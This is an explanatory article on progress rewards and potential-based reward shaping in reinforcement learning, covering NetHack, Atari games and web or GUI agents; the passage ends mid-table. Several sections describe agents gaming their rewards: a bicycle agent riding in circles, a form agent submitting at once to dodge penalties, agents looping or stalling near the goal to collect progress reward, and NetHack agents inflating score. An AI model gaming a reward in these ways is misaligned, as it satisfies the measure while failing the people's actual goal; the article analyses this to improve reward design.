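# Progress rewards in reinforcement learning, from NetHack to web and GUI tasks

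## Sparse rewards and the idea of paying for progress

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that whatever brought more reward becomes more likely. In many useful tasks the reward comes only at the end, so a program that has never reached the end has nothing to learn from. One remedy is a progress reward, which the program receives for getting further along the task, as estimated by a function trained on examples. Researchers have tried progress rewards on robots and computer games, and more recently on programs that operate websites and phone apps.

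### The vocabulary, on a booking site

A GUI (graphical user interface) agent is a program that operates software through its screen. Its task might be to book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 12 May. The environment is then the website, the browser and the airline's servers. The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including the seats left on each plane. The agent sees only part of the state, through an observation such as a screenshot or the page's code. An action is one click, one piece of typing or one scroll. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GUI agents in much the same terms.

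The policy is the agent's rule for assigning a probability to each possible next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. In current GUI agents, the policy is usually a large language model that can also read images. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt. The agent is trained to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Later rewards usually count for less. Each further step multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the eighth step adds 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, to the return.

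The obvious reward for the booking agent is 1 when the site confirms the right ticket and 0 at every step before that. According to Hu and colleagues, sparse rewards like this are standard for GUI tasks, and a trajectory is usually 50 to 200 steps long.

### Why luck does not find the reward

An untrained agent has to reach its first success by chance. *Learning About Progress From Experts* (Bruce, Anand and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned progress reward in NetHack, a dungeon game with 121 actions. If an agent picks at random among 121 actions at each step, and the task needs ten particular actions in order, the chance of success in one attempt is (1/121)¹⁰, about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹. At a billion attempts a second, the first reward would take about 21,000 years on average.

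If the agent is instead rewarded for each correct step as it happens, it needs 121 tries on average to find the first action, keeps it, and needs another 121 to find the second. It has the whole sequence after about 1,210 tries. The main argument for rewarding progress is that the agent can find the ten actions one at a time instead of having to get them all right in a single attempt.

The calculation exaggerates, of course. Real tasks allow more than one route, and no present-day GUI agent clicks at random, since a pretrained language model already has a fair idea of what a date field is for. But a better starting policy changes the base of the power and leaves the exponent where it was. If the model picks a right action nine times in ten, and one wrong action ruins the attempt, it finishes a ten-step task 35% of the time, a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts, and a 200-step task less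 than once in a billion. (This too is pessimistic, because agents can often recover from a slip.)

In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) trained a small neural network from scratch on a practice flight-booking form with three fields and up to 300 possible actions. The reward was +1 for a correct form and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The network never completed the form, even after they gave it a built-in way to match words in the instruction with words on the page. It learned to press "submit" at the first step, because that ended the episode with the smallest total penalty. When they removed the step penalty, the agent either did the same or acted at random until time ran out.

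The agent then received a third of the total reward for each field it filled in correctly. Opening the date picker without choosing a date earned nothing. With these rewards and the word matching, the agent solved the task completely. The rewards alone were not enough, because without the word matching the network could not connect the instruction to the fields. Starting the agent on partly completed forms instead, again with the word matching, brought it above 90%.

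### Which step deserved the credit

Even an agent that sometimes succeeds faces credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions produced the outcome. A policy-gradient update, the usual method for training language-model agents, adjusts the policy's parameters after an attempt. It makes the actions taken more probable if the attempt scored well and less probable if it scored badly, in proportion to the score. In the simplest version, REINFORCE, every action gets the same score, which is the return of the whole attempt.

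A better score for an action is its advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the average return expected from that state. A click that doesn't change the agent's expected return has an advantage of zero, whatever happens later. But V has to be estimated. The older algorithm PPO trains a second model to do this, typically one about as large as the policy.

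*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, dispenses with the second model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose the booking agent makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every step of a successful attempt gets +1.73 and every step of a failed one gets −0.58. In one failed attempt, the agent may have filled in everything correctly until it mistyped the card number, while in another it wandered off to a hotel advertisement. The update treats the steps of both attempts alike. If all eight attempts fail, every step gets zero and the update has no training signal.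 Hu and colleagues report that the developers of UI-TARS, a GUI agent from ByteDance, kept old successful trajectories as a stopgap and used them whenever a whole batch scored zero.

This becomes cruder as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-repair set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). GRPO would give one wrong call at turn 3 the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

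Outcome rewards favor useful actions on average, but the average takes many attempts to emerge. Choosing the right date, for example, is more common in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over enough attempts it receives positive credit. Zhang estimates, from a scaling argument rather than a measurement, that with 100 turns and a yes-or-no reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly a hundred times lower than in a single-turn task. *ClawGUI* (2026) describes a framework for training GUI agents and reports a measured comparison. Replacing GRPO with GiGPO, a variant that compares steps starting from the same intermediate state, raised success on a set of phone tasks from 14.5% to 17.1%. The gain is modest and comes from one benchmark, but it suggests that finer credit helps. GiGPO achieved it without a progress function, so progress rewards are not the only way to assign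 credit more finely.

### Three things "progress" can mean

A progress function takes a state, or a pair of states, and estimates how far the task has advanced. *PROGRM* (2025), a paper on training phone agents, uses booking a flight as its own illustration and defines progress as the percentage of the task completed, a number between 0 and 1. The progress reward at step t is then the gain over the last k steps:

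reward = Prog(sₜ) − Prog(sₜ₋ₖ)

where k is the history length. Suppose the airline's site has already filled in Lisbon, so that the agent still has five things to get right: the destination, the date, the search, the choice of flight and the payment. Each is worth 0.2. In the attempt below the agent takes eight steps, one of which wastes time and one of which undoes earlier work. All the values are invented for illustration.

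| Step | Action | Time elapsed | Share completed | Progress reward (gain in share, k = 1) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0 | 0 | | 0.30 |
| 1 | Enters Oslo as destination | 0.125 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.32 |
| 2 | Scrolls down, finds nothing | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Picks 12 May | 0.375 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Presses "search" | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | Presses the back button | 0.625 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.40 |
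| 6 | Presses "search" again | 0.75 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.42 |
| 7 | Selects the cheapest flight | 0.875 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.85 |
| 8 | Pays | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | 1.00 |

The gains in share add up to exactly 1, even when the agent takes detours. Going back gives a reward of −0.2 and searching again gives +0.2, so the agent gains nothing by repeating this. A 1999 theorem on reward shaping gives the conditions under which rewards of this kind leave the best policy unchanged. The reward also depends on the history length, k. With k = 2, the useless scroll at step 2 would receive a reward of 0.2, because the comparison would reach back past the useful step before it.

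Elapsed time is the easiest measure of progress to obtain. In a recording of someone competent, later usually means closer to done, so each step's position in the recording can serve as its progress value without extra labelling. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a model on videos of experts to predict the temporal distance, or number of steps, between two observations. Bruce and colleagues did much the same with recorded games. The weakness is that wasted steps earn as much as useful ones. In the table, the scroll and the back button get 0.125 each under this measure, the same as the payment. *PROGRM* makes this objection to labelling step t of a T-step attempt as t/T, and adds that the rule gives no sensible labels for failed attempts, which may still have got halfway. Over many good recordings the wasted steps partly average out, so the objection is strongest when the recordings come from a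 clumsy agent.

Measuring progress as the share of the task completed handles both the scroll and the back button correctly. But someone has to decide what the parts of the task are and how much each is worth, and there is no objective answer to whether choosing a flight is one fifth of booking it. The share completed can also be hard to tell from the screen. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a robot picking up its second object may look just as it did picking up the first. A form for the second passenger poses the same problem, and a progress function that uses only the current screen will get it wrong.

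The last column instead counts a step as progress if it raises the chance of eventually succeeding, an idea that *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) developed for mathematical reasoning. This increase is the advantage again, computed for each step. In the example, the agent often picks the wrong flight, so getting past step 7 accounts for 0.43 of the total gain of 0.70, although measuring the share completed gives it no more credit than typing "Oslo". The larger credit for step 7 seems right for training, but the chance of success depends on who is acting. For an expert who would complete the booking from any of these screens, every value in the column would be close to 1.00, and no step would count as progress.

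### Reward models and their labels

A live website gives the agent no reward, even at the end of a task. An outcome reward model (ORM) supplies one by judging whether the whole trajectory succeeded, which it has been trained to do. The reward is still just as sparse, and *PROGRM* criticises ORMs for penalising every useful step of an attempt that eventually fails.

A process reward model (PRM) scores individual steps. Some PRMs measure progress, while others judge whether a step is correct. A step can be correct without making progress, as when an agent re-reads an itinerary. GRPO can easily use PRM scores. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version that normalises the step scores across the group and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, instead add process rewards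 to the ordinary outcome advantage. As of October 2026, they still blame sparse outcome rewards for inefficient learning in GUI agents.

Both kinds of model are trained on examples labeled with the right answers. An ORM needs one label per attempt, success or failure, while a progress function needs one per step, like the 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 in the table. A recording of screens and clicks does not contain these per-step labels. Gur and colleagues could compute theirs because they had built a practice page and knew its correct final form, but there is no such answer key for an arbitrary task on an arbitrary site.

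One could estimate the chance of success at each step by restarting from that point many times and counting how often the agent finishes. This works for mathematics, where restarting means feeding a piece of text back into the model, but it is slow on a website. Hu and colleagues put a single GUI action at half a second to two seconds, so ten restarts from each step of a 50-step attempt, run one after another, would take roughly two to seven hours. *PROGRM* notes that many phone and web environments cannot return to a mid-task state. Some actions, such as paying for a ticket, are also irreversible.

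The remaining sources of labels are people, other models, and rules applied to the trajectories themselves. The robotics survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the choice as a trade-off between meaning and scale. People notice things that elapsed time and state variables don't capture, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. A model can label millions of steps, but its mistakes end up in the labels.

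## Reward shaping and early learned measures of progress, 1999 to 2022

In the 1990s, researchers often wrote extra rewards by hand to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. These rewards could lead to the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote the episode to introduce the theorem that shows how to avoid this problem.

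The theorem comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds this to the ordinary reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the agent's discount factor. Under the conditions below, the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward. A progress function can serve as Φ, which makes F a progress reward. An inaccurate Φ may slow learning but doesn't change which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the rewards other than rescaling them or adding a reward of this form may lead to a worse policy.

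### Why the extra reward cancels

Suppose an attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. The extra rewards, each discounted by its position in the sequence, add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᴺ⁻¹(γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears twice, with the same power of γ and opposite signs, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes. Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, and only the last term can depend on its actions, so detours and loops earn nothing by themselves.

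The proof of the theorem, as Klassen presents it, uses the Bellman equation. This says that the best achievable return after an action, Q*(s, a), is the expected value of the next reward plus γ times the best return from the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. But this is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the best action stays the best. The same shift applies to the values of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

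The equation also suggests aiming for a potential Φ(s) equal to the best achievable return from s. All the optimal values in the shaped task then become zero, and the agent no longer has to look ahead because the best action is the one with the highest expected immediate reward.

The conditions are that Φ depends on the state alone and that the γ in F is the one the agent uses to discount its rewards. Klassen adds that when γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state that gives no further reward. The potential must also be zero wherever an attempt stops, as Grześ (2017) showed with a small example in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can finish in one of two states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of zero, the agent gets 1000γ for finishing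 in the first state and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it wrongly prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

The problem comes from cutting the attempt short. If the agent stayed in the final state forever, it would keep receiving γΦ − Φ at every step, and with γ below 1 those small losses would add up to exactly the leftover term. Training software normally stops at the goal, so the agent never receives those losses. Withholding the shaping reward on the last transition doesn't help, because the same imbalance could exist one state earlier. Grześ instead treats the potential of the last state as zero, even when the attempt runs out of time. The same state keeps its usual potential in any attempt that continues past it.

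### Four cases in a corridor

In this example, an agent moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 5. It starts at 0, the goal is at 5, and at each step it can go forward, go back or wait. The potential is the position divided by 5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table shows the total discounted progress reward for three kinds of behaviour under three rules, excluding any reward for success.

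| Progress reward | Walks straight to the goal | Steps between 0 and 1 forever | Walks to 4 and waits forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 1 at the goal | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Φ(s′), the level of progress | 2.29 | 1.05 | 6.88 |

Under the correct rule, an agent that walks straight to the goal receives 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12, and then −0.80 as the potential drops to zero. After discounting, the final loss exactly cancels the earlier gains. Moving from position 1 to 2 and back gives 0.16 and then −0.22, or −0.038 after discounting. Waiting at position 1 for two steps also gives −0.038, so the total over a whole attempt is the same whether the agent paces or waits.

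The second rule leaves the discount out of the difference. A step forward now earns 0.2 and the step back loses 0.2, but the loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.18. Each round trip therefore earns 0.02, discounted to its start. Leaving out the discount adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct reward, so at every step the agent receives an extra reward equal to a tenth of its current progress.

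In this corridor the leak is harmless, since walking to the goal still earns far more than pacing. It matters more when the agent must first move away from the goal. Suppose the agent is at position 4 and the last door needs a key from position 0. Fetching the key and walking to the goal earns a total progress reward of −0.15, because the losses come before the gains. The agent does better to stay put unless success is worth more than about 0.35, whereas under the correct rule any positive reward for success is enough. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave out this discount in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* and state that the classical guarantee does not apply to their method.

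The third rule rewards the agent for how far along it is rather than for getting further. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of robot locomotion, calls this direct reward shaping. An agent waiting at position 4 receives 0.8 at every step, for a total value of 8 from that point on. Stepping into the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, so the agent does better by finishing only if success adds a bonus of more than 7.

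The fourth case concerns partial credit at the end of an attempt. If γ is 1 and the final potential is left unchanged, an attempt that starts from zero earns a total progress reward equal to its final progress, which is why the rewards in the flight-booking example added up to 1. Suppose one policy always stops at 0.9, while another reaches the goal 60% of the time and otherwise ends at 0.2, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If progress is the only reward, the first policy earns more even though it never reaches the goal.

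Suppose we add a reward of 1 for success and multiply the progress reward by a weight w. The policy that always stops earns 0.9w, and the policy that sometimes succeeds earns 0.6 + 0.68w. The second policy is better when w is below 0.6/0.22, or about 2.73. If it reaches the goal only 10% of the time, that threshold falls to about 0.16. Partial credit is therefore most likely to favor the policy that always stops early in training, when success is rare and the agent most needs the extra reward.

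### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, found a simpler way to get the same effect. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action and corrects it after every step. One learner receives potential-based rewards, while a second receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step.

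The first step in the corridor shows why. Suppose both learners go from position 1 to position 2, and the first learner's estimates all start at zero. Its correction is proportional to the shaping reward, 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16. The second learner subtracts its initial guess for position 1, 0.2, from the discounted guess for position 2, 0.36, and also gets 0.16. The two also choose actions with the same probabilities if the choice depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state, as it does in nearly all the usual methods.

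A potential is a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. A poor potential can therefore slow learning without changing the best policy. Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In deterministic environments, starting with estimates that are too high avoids this.

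The proof covers Q-learning and extends to related methods that update one estimate from the next. GRPO, the group-comparison algorithm common in training language-model agents, does not use such estimates. Suppose GRPO scores each attempt by the sum of its rewards. A progress reward that meets all the theorem's conditions then adds −Φ(s₀) to each score. Every attempt in the group starts from the same state, so this amount is the same for all of them, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Eight failed bookings would still produce no training signal. Ranking a failure that got 80% of the way above one that got 20% requires keeping the final potential in the sum, which gives up the guarantee and brings back the risk from partial credit.

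If training scores each step by the rewards that follow it, the shaping lowers the score of every action taken in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). This can make the updates less noisy, but it still doesn't change their average direction.

### Longer gaps and pairs of states

If the history length k is greater than 1, the sum still telescopes, provided that the progress function looks at one state at a time. With γ = 1, and with comparisons in the first k steps reaching back only to the start, the rewards over N steps (N at least k) add up to

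Φ(s_N) + Φ(s_N₋₁) + … + Φ(s_N₋ₖ₊₁) − kΦ(s₀)

The potentials cancel except those of the start and the last k states. With k = 2, an agent earns 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 whether it walks straight down the corridor or steps back once near the beginning. With a discount factor below 1, the later potential must be multiplied by γᵏ for the cancellation to work.

A larger k also makes progress count for more, because the total now contains k final potentials instead of one. With k = 4, a weight of 1 acts roughly like a weight of 4 did before. That is above 2.73, the weight at which the policy that never finishes became the better one.

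A function that estimates the progress between two states has no such protection against rewarding loops. Bruce and colleagues' NetHack model and *TimeRewarder* both work from pairs of observations. Suppose a model learns only from recordings of people walking forward. Having seen no retreats, it may give +0.2 for the step from state 1 to state 2 but only −0.05 for the step back. An agent that moves back and forth between the two then earns 0.15 per round trip.

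Requiring the value from A to B to be exactly the negative of the value from B to A stops an agent from earning reward by going back and forth between two states, but it doesn't rule out longer loops. If a model gives +0.1 for going from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, each circuit earns 0.3. To rule out all such loops, the values have to be additive, so that A to B plus B to C always equals A to C. An additive function is just a difference between single-state potentials, where each state's potential is its value measured from any fixed reference state. Whether an agent exploits a non-additive model depends on whether it can actually complete the loop, and it can find such loops during training even if nobody has looked for them.

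### From written potentials to recordings

The first potentials were formulas. Klassen describes two that Ng and colleagues tested in grid worlds, where each move went the intended way with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. One was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. The other was for a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. It rose by a fifth of the estimated length of the journey with each flag, so it was an early, handwritten measure of the share of the task completed.

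The designer needs a map and the agent's position on it to write such a formula, and the screen alone provides neither. The standard test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and avoids traps through a series of rooms. Random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018).

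In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) measured progress using videos that players had posted online. The videos did not record which buttons the players had pressed, and they differed from the agent's screen in size and colour. To compare the videos with the agent's screen, the researchers trained a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The network learned to do this by predicting how far apart two frames of a video were, choosing from six ranges between 0 and 200 frames. It also learned to predict the distance between a frame and a snippet of sound, because game sounds often mark important events, such as picking up a key.

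They then took one video and placed a checkpoint every 16 frames. The agent received 0.5 whenever the embedding of its own screen was similar enough to a checkpoint's. Only the next two checkpoints counted at any time, so the agent could not collect the same one twice. This prevents the agent from earning rewards by looping, without using a potential function, although the agent also loses nothing by going back. The rewards add up to half the number of checkpoints collected and remain in the agent's total return, so it has a reason to follow the video even where the video is a poor guide to scoring points.

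For each game, Aytar and colleagues' method needed three videos to train the embedding and one more for the checkpoints, with no labelling. An agent trained only on the checkpoint reward averaged 37,233 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, against 4,743 for an average human player, and reached 58,175 when the game's own score was added. Without the video, the same learning algorithm never scored. The method also beat the human average in *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*. When it compared raw pixels instead of embeddings, the agent made progress only in *Private Eye*, so much of the benefit came from learning which images represent the same situation.

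Zhao, Topcu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations*, applied a similar idea to a robot arm. Their method needs a few successful demonstrations, including the actions taken. At each step, it finds the demonstration image closest to the robot's current camera image, again using a learned embedding. If the two are closer than consecutive demonstration images are on average, the robot receives an extra reward of αⁿ, where α is a number below 1 and n is the number of steps that were left in the demonstration at that point, so the reward rises towards the end of the task. With a handful of demonstrations, a real arm learned manipulation tasks from scratch in a few hours. In simulation, the method needed less experience than the methods they compared it with.

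Unlike the video checkpoints, this reward can be collected repeatedly. It is given for a level of progress, so the calculation for the third corridor rule applies. With α and γ both at 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, a robot that waits one step short of success collects 0.8 per step, for a discounted total of 8. Finishing is better only if the reward for success is more than 8. Zhao and colleagues include a step penalty and a reward for success, so whether the robot does better by finishing depends on how those two amounts compare with the progress reward.

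### Moving the starting point

Salimans and Chen left the game's rewards unchanged and used a demonstration to decide where the agent should start. They recorded one game of *Montezuma's Revenge*, about 15 minutes long, with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training began near the end of the recording. To learn to fetch the first key, for example, the agent started a single jump away from it. Once at least 20% of the parallel attempts from a given point matched the demonstrator's score, the starting point moved earlier in the recording, until the agent was playing from the beginning.

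In a toy corridor of N steps, where one of two actions leads forward and the other sends the agent off a cliff, random exploration needs around 2ᴺ steps to find the reward. If the agent starts next to the reward and its starting point is gradually moved back, it has only one new decision to learn at a time, and the total number of steps grows roughly as N². Gur and colleagues used the same principle when they started their agent on partly completed booking forms.

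The trained agent scored 74,500, more than the 71,500 in the demonstration, because it picked up more diamonds. It also departed from the demonstrated route at one point by using a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers had not known about. They list Aytar and colleagues' method at 41,098, not the 58,175 above, and warn that there was no standard way to compare scores on this game. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so they could not repeat it to see how reliable it was. The average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on two other games, *Pitfall!* and *Gravitar*.

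Because the agent is rewarded with the real score, it has no progress reward to exploit. However, the environment must be able to restart from any point in the recording. An Atari emulator can do this, but many websites and phone apps cannot.

### Learning the distance to a goal

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, used no demonstrations. They measured progress by the number of steps the agent itself typically takes to get from one state to another. After the agent makes some attempts, a network learns to predict the number of steps between pairs of states from the same attempt, by minimising the squared error. The agent then trains to reach a goal state g, receiving a reward of −d(s, g) at every step, where d(s, g) is the predicted distance from the current state s to the goal. The cycle repeats with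 new attempts.

To choose the goal, a person looks at the final states of several recent attempts and picks the one closest to what they want. The available states get better as the agent improves. In eight hours and with ten such choices, a robotic hand with nine joints learned from camera images to turn a valve 180 degrees. It did about as well as a standard algorithm whose reward was the true distance to the target angle. In simulated walking and running tasks, the method used 100 choices, made by a program instead of a person. On all but one task, it learned faster and ended up performing better than an earlier preference-based method that used 750 queries.

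The reward again depends on the current level of progress rather than the change in it, but because it is never positive, the agent no longer gains by waiting. An agent that stops one step from the goal loses about 1 at every step until it moves on. However, an agent can escape negative rewards by ending the attempt, as Gur and colleagues' network did when it learned to press "submit" immediately.

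Hartikainen and colleagues added up distances along the way, instead of always choosing the step that brings the goal closest, because the learned distance does not account for failures. Its training pairs come only from attempts that reached the second state. Suppose one route takes two steps but often ends in a trap, while another takes three and always works. The learned distance is two however likely the trap is, so an agent that simply minimises it will take the risky route. If the agent minimises the sum of distances instead, any time it spends stuck far from the goal adds to the total. In their simulated valve task, always taking the step with the smallest predicted distance failed completely, even though that environment had no randomness. They say they do not fully understand why.

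In simulation, the learned distance worked whether the agent had exact measurements of the valve or only images, while a reward of −1 per step until the goal was reached worked only with exact measurements. But the distance describes the current policy, so it has to be learned again from fresh attempts as the policy changes. Hartikainen and colleagues name this as a main limitation because it prevented them from training the distance on previously collected experience.

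## NetHack and the limits of novelty bonuses, 2020 to 2022

*Montezuma's Revenge* has the same rooms in every game, so Aytar and colleagues could have their agent follow the route in a single video. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, builds a new dungeon for every game, so no single route works in all of them.

The player controls a hero on a map made of letters and symbols. The hero must descend more than 50 levels to find the Amulet of Yendor, carry it out of the dungeon, and cross five very difficult final levels to offer it to a god. Players call this "ascending". Death is permanent, and the next game starts with a new hero in a new dungeon. According to Bruce and colleagues, a full game can take experienced players more than 24 hours and 30,000 actions.

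*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) uses Medusa to show how complicated the game is. Her gaze kills. To reach her, the hero has to cross water, which rusts armour, ruins scrolls and may hide a kraken that drowns the hero. A can of grease protects against all of these dangers, but a cursed can makes the hero drop their weapon. The hero can fight Medusa with a towel over their eyes, or kill her by holding up a mirror. An agent that makes a mistake here has to play all the way back down to Medusa before it can try something else.

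### The learning environment and its tasks

Küttler and colleagues connected unmodified NetHack to standard reinforcement learning software. On a laptop it ran about 14,400 steps per second, compared with 900 for *Montezuma's Revenge*, which makes training on a billion steps practical. The agent observes the map, the hero's statistics and possessions, and the latest message from the game. Its 93 actions consist of 16 movements and 77 commands such as eating, kicking and praying. Other experiments count the keys differently, so Bruce and colleagues report 121.

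Many of these keys do different things in different situations. Throwing a dagger, for example, takes one key to throw, one to choose the dagger and one for the direction. In their experiments, Küttler and colleagues let the agent only move, search, kick and eat.

"The NetHack Learning Environment" defines seven tasks. Later work on progress rewards mainly uses three of them. In the Score task, the reward at each step is the increase in the game's own score. In Scout, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every map square it uncovers. In Oracle, it receives a sparse reward of 1,000 for reaching a character called the Oracle, who is found somewhere between levels five and nine. All seven tasks also have a penalty of 0.001 for actions that use no game time, such as walking into a wall.

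### Why the score misleads

NetHack's score rises when the hero kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a deeper level. Unlike the share of a booking completed, which stops at 1, the score can keep rising without the hero getting any closer to the amulet. New monsters keep appearing, so an agent can earn points by staying on the first level and killing weak ones.

Küttler and colleagues recommended the score as a rough measure of early progress, although they knew it was flawed because some expert players win while deliberately keeping it low. Humans who play well do usually score higher. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), a report on a competition for NetHack agents, gives an average score of 6.98 million for winning human games, although a player can win with as little as 12,200.

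The relationship is weaker when people design agents to maximise the score. Several teams in the competition kept their heroes near the top of the dungeon to protect them from dangerous monsters. The organisers think this contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because a hero who doesn't explore runs out of food. They concluded that many teams had raised their scores at the expense of getting deeper, and suggested measuring achievements instead. (BALROG, a later benchmark for language models, has its own measure of progression.)

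In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) report both score and dungeon depth. On average, their best neural agent scored 1,551 points but reached only dungeon level 1.09. Another of their agents scored lower, at 1,318 points, but got slightly deeper, to level 1.36.

Staying on the first level can also be a sensible way to prepare for deeper ones. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), AutoAscend, the hand-written program that won the competition, stays there until its hero reaches experience level 8 and then descends quickly. The score rises in the same way whether an agent is preparing to descend or will never leave.

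### Rewarding the agent for seeing something new

Before learned progress rewards, the usual remedy for sparse rewards was to pay the agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The total reward at step t is

rₜ = eₜ + iₜ

where eₜ is the task's reward and iₜ is a novelty bonus. The simplest bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the state. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. In a large game, however, the agent sees most exact states at most once, so counting visits reveals little.

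Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a prediction error. Their method, RND, uses two neural networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The second, f̂, learns to predict the output of the first from the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction:

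i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The random network's outputs are arbitrary, but the second network predicts them well only for observations like those it has trained on. Its prediction error is therefore large for an unfamiliar screen and shrinks as it trains on more screens like that one.

Earlier methods rewarded errors in predicting the next observation, which can attract an agent to anything random, such as a television showing static. RND avoids this problem because f always gives the same output for the same screen. With RND and the game's own rewards, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. With the bonus alone, agents still consistently found more than half.

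In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that agents with novelty bonuses forget how to reach promising places, or fail to get back because they try random actions on the way. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of states it has reached, grouping similar ones into cells. It picks a cell, returns to it, explores from there and adds any new cells to the archive. The simplest way to return is to load a saved simulator state, though one version trains a policy to get there instead. A final stage trains an agent on the best trajectories, using a modified form of Salimans and Chen's method of starting the agent near the end of a trajectory.

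Go-Explore's trained agent averaged 43,791 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* with cells made by shrinking the game's image. It averaged 1.73 million, above the human record of 1.2 million, when the cells recorded the room, the hero's coordinates, the level and the keys collected. On a simulated task of putting an object on one of four shelves, Go-Explore found solutions for all four. An agent with a count-based novelty bonus and the same cells found none, despite 50 times as much experience.

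### What happened in NetHack

Küttler and colleagues trained agents for a billion steps with and without RND, using four kinds of hero. The table shows how often the agents found the stairs down from the first level within 1,000 steps, and their average score in the Score task.

| Hero | Found stairs, no bonus | Found stairs, RND | Score, no bonus | Score, RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monk | 77% | 91% | 748 | 780 |
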